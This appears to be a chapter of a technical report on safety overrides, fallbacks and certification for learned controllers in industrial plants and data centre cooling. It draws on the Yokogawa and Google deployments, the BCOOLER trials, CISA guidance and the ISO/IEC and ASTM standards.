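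Yokogawa doesn't report how often an interlock acted or an operator stopped the policy. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff were not worried about giving it control, since they could switch it off and return to normal operation, which for these valves meant manual control. The fallback therefore depends on skilled operators, who get less practice the longer the policy runs.

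### A gas plant with several policies

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant, owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several coordinated policies control a unit that uses liquid amine to absorb acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the policies on a simulator and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process.

The savings in the table are initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. Yokogawa also reports that operators intervened by hand much less often, but gives no count or baseline. The announcement describes the safety arrangements only as the functions of the existing plant, and the policies connect to that plant through the same Yokogawa control system as at Yokkaichi. The announcement is good evidence that a large company was willing to let learned policies control a hazardous process,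 but it gives almost no information about how the limits performed.

### Two checks on Google's cooling

Google's AI system for data centre cooling began in 2016 by recommending settings, which operators entered by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how much energy different actions would use. The software discards actions it is unsure about and those that would break limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

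The second check runs on site, so it protects against faults in the cloud software. If an update deleted a temperature limit from the first list, the local system would still enforce its own. The two checks would protect much less against a bad sensor if both used its reading, which is also why an override shouldn't share a transmitter with the primary controller.

If the policy breaks a limit, the system automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state. Conventional rules can take over, and operators can leave AI control at any time. Gamble and Gao also kept the policy inside a narrower range than necessary, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety, much as a process engineer uses back-off.

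The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Both figures are relative to the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the period could explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao don't report how many actions were rejected or how many failovers occurred.

Whether this was reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that the controller was not a form of predictive control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, provides some evidence, as it describes its core algorithm as similar to the data centre one. The label matters little for judging an override, because neural networks fitted to data chose the actions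 either way.

### A fairer test in two buildings

Luo and colleagues' case has the best measurements of these. Their policy, BCOOLER, controlled the chilled-water plants at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It mostly chose setpoints for ordinary controllers to track, whereas the policy at Yokkaichi moved the valves directly.

At each five-minute step, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 candidate actions that respected 59 limits on the actions themselves. A group of neural networks predicted how each candidate would affect energy use and 24 measurements that also had limits. BCOOLER dropped any candidate that might break one of these limits, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change the action before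 it reached the equipment.

The policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This is much more convincing evidence of savings than a comparison with past years. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment was close to its capacity and the policy had fewer options.

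BCOOLER stayed within most of the 24 measurement limits most of the time, at rates similar to the rule-based controller's. Small violations were acceptable because most were soft limits on comfort and operation. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers had to correct the limits. Comparing the two controllers is useful because a violation rate by itself could reflect a bad policy or a badly chosen limit.

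The project also ran into conflicting limits, a familiar problem with selectors. Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits precisely, and sometimes no action satisfied all the limits on actions. One limit on measurements was a formula with several nested minimums and maximums. The engineers resolved the conflicts by working out with the managers which limits were necessary, a task that is harder during an emergency than before startup.

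The results show how often measurements crossed their limits, but not how much each of the three layers affected that rate. The violation rate could be the same whether the building system changed one action in ten or none.

### What a quiet run can show

An interlock that nobody needed in a year of operation has a clean record whether or not it works. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of demands, meaning occasions when the plant needed the interlock. To show with 95% confidence that an override fails at most one time in ten, engineers need 29 demands in a row without a failure, because an override that fails one time in ten has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At two demands a year, that would take more than 14 years.

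Deliberate tests are quicker than waiting for real disturbances. Engineers can repeat the override's commissioning tests, and they can feed the filter unsafe commands while a conventional controller runs the plant, then compare the filter's corrections with the right answers. Neither kind of test covers every way a real disturbance could develop, but both count as demands on the safety layer, unlike a month in which it never had to act.

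A run without demands is better evidence about the policy. If a year passes without one, and demands occur at random, engineers can be 95% confident that the policy causes fewer than three a year under similar conditions. This conclusion holds only if they know that no demands occurred.

Plants could publish such numbers with little effort. A log like the one for McMillan's batch reactor could record how often the filter changed a command, by how much, and for which limit.

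### Advice from security agencies

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. It advises plants to:

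- provide a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for performance and safety at which the plant leaves AI control
- limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop
- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to the existing safety procedures

The installations already follow much of this advice. But the policy at Yokkaichi moves valves while people only monitor it. CISA wants plants to limit this arrangement because a problem can grow before operators notice it. CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which matters at a plant whose fallback is a person working two valves by hand.

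CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They don't rule out other learned components in safety functions, though they warn that AI may not meet the required safety standards. They leave the choice of thresholds to each plant.

A human in the loop is not always a safeguard. ISO/IEC (2024) give the example of a driver who takes control of an automated car because it seems to be going too slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. Similarly, the operators at Yokkaichi who wanted to stop the policy couldn't tell whether its unfamiliar moves were mistakes. Returning a plant to manual control is a safe fallback only if the operator has enough time and understands the state of the process.

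### May a learned component be part of the safety function?

The black ice example comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that describes methods but does not set requirements. It builds on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard behind the process industry's IEC 61511, and classifies AI by where it is used and how well engineers can verify it. The table covers the hardest case, a component that no known method can adequately verify, and learning during operation.

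| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Route for a component that nobody can adequately verify | May it keep learning in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety system | None known | No |
| B | In the tools used to develop the safety system | None known | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | None known | No |
| D | Outside it, and isolated so that it has no effect on it | Existing standards | Yes |

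A learned component can therefore be part of the safety function in principle. If engineers can review it fully under existing standards, as with a simple linear model whose few numbers they can check, those standards apply. If they can't, but extra testing and analysis would make up for it, ISO/IEC suggest additional requirements. ISO/IEC expect most deep learning models to fall into this second group or a third, for which extra testing and analysis would not be enough. They also note that some functional safety standards forbid AI altogether.

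A learned primary controller is outside the safety function, but that doesn't automatically put it at level D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant's safety system has to act, and a primary controller can easily do that. Level D requires both isolation and control of the AI's behaviour. On this reading, an override with its own sensor and verified limits could help move a policy from level C to level D, which would make it possible to approve a large neural network. A policy that keeps learning during operation, like BCOOLER with its daily retraining, would need level D in any plant where it could affect a safety function.

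ISO/IEC describe three designs for containing an AI component. A monitor can switch to a conventional backup controller, a supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe set of actions, or several different AI components can vote. The monitor may itself use AI, but engineers must then justify that it is independent enough of the component it monitors. For processes with inertia, ISO/IEC recommend checking that a safe state is still reachable, and suggest barrier functions for setting the limits. They warn that crude fixed limits can leave the AI so little freedom that it only imitates the limiter and brings the plant no benefit.

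A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for Part 1, lists both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document covers how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

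In aviation, ASTM F3269 sets out a practice for using an override with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. The standards body ASTM first issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. Like Simplex, it adds a monitor, a switch and a simpler recovery function. These three parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function's hazards call for, but the complex function itself doesn't have to, so the safety case doesn't rest on the learned component. An applicant still has to persuade the aviation authority that the arrangement is adequate for a particular aircraft.

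### Certify the override, or the policy as well?

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) argues for relying on the conventional controller. It starts with a fallback controller that is already guaranteed to reach its goal, such as a well-understood PD or predictive controller, then adds a learned policy to improve performance while preserving that guarantee. This requires no proof about the policy itself, even after retraining.

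Jang and colleagues want evidence about the policy as well as the safety layer. They argue that runtime filters and failure detectors improve safety but don't settle whether a plant manager should deploy a particular policy at all. They also attribute the rarity of learned controllers in industry to the lack of certification for policies. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yokogawa and Google deployed theirs without a formal certificate. But Yokogawa did test its policy on a simulator, on past data and on live data before closing the loop, so in practice it relied on evidence about both the policy and the safety layer.

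The theorem about invariant safe sets supports certifying the override alone, because a perfect override works however often the policy triggers it. Real equipment sometimes fails, so the accident rate also depends on how often the override is needed. For example, a trip with 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If a PID loop needs the trip once in ten years, accidents occur about once in 1,000 years. If a learned policy instead pushes the process to the trip point every week, almost any hidden failure would lead to an accident before the next test. Accidents would then occur about once in 50 years, which is 20 times as often with the same trip.

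A safety case therefore needs some limit on how often the policy triggers the protective layers behind it. The plant can enforce one without anyone having to understand the neural network. It can count the demands on those layers and return to the conventional controller after the first demand on the trip, or after a set number of override interventions in a day, until engineers have found the cause. CISA's thresholds for leaving AI control could set this limit. The counter and the switch would have to be independent of the policy, and the conventional controller must be able to take over from any state the policy leaves the process in.

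The plant also needs to test the policy itself for any harm that the limits don't cover. An override on a column's liquid level doesn't ensure that the butadiene is pure enough to sell, or that the policy won't waste steam while staying within every limit. But a certificate like Jang and colleagues' allows failure in up to one scenario in twenty, so it could not replace a trip where a failure could kill someone.
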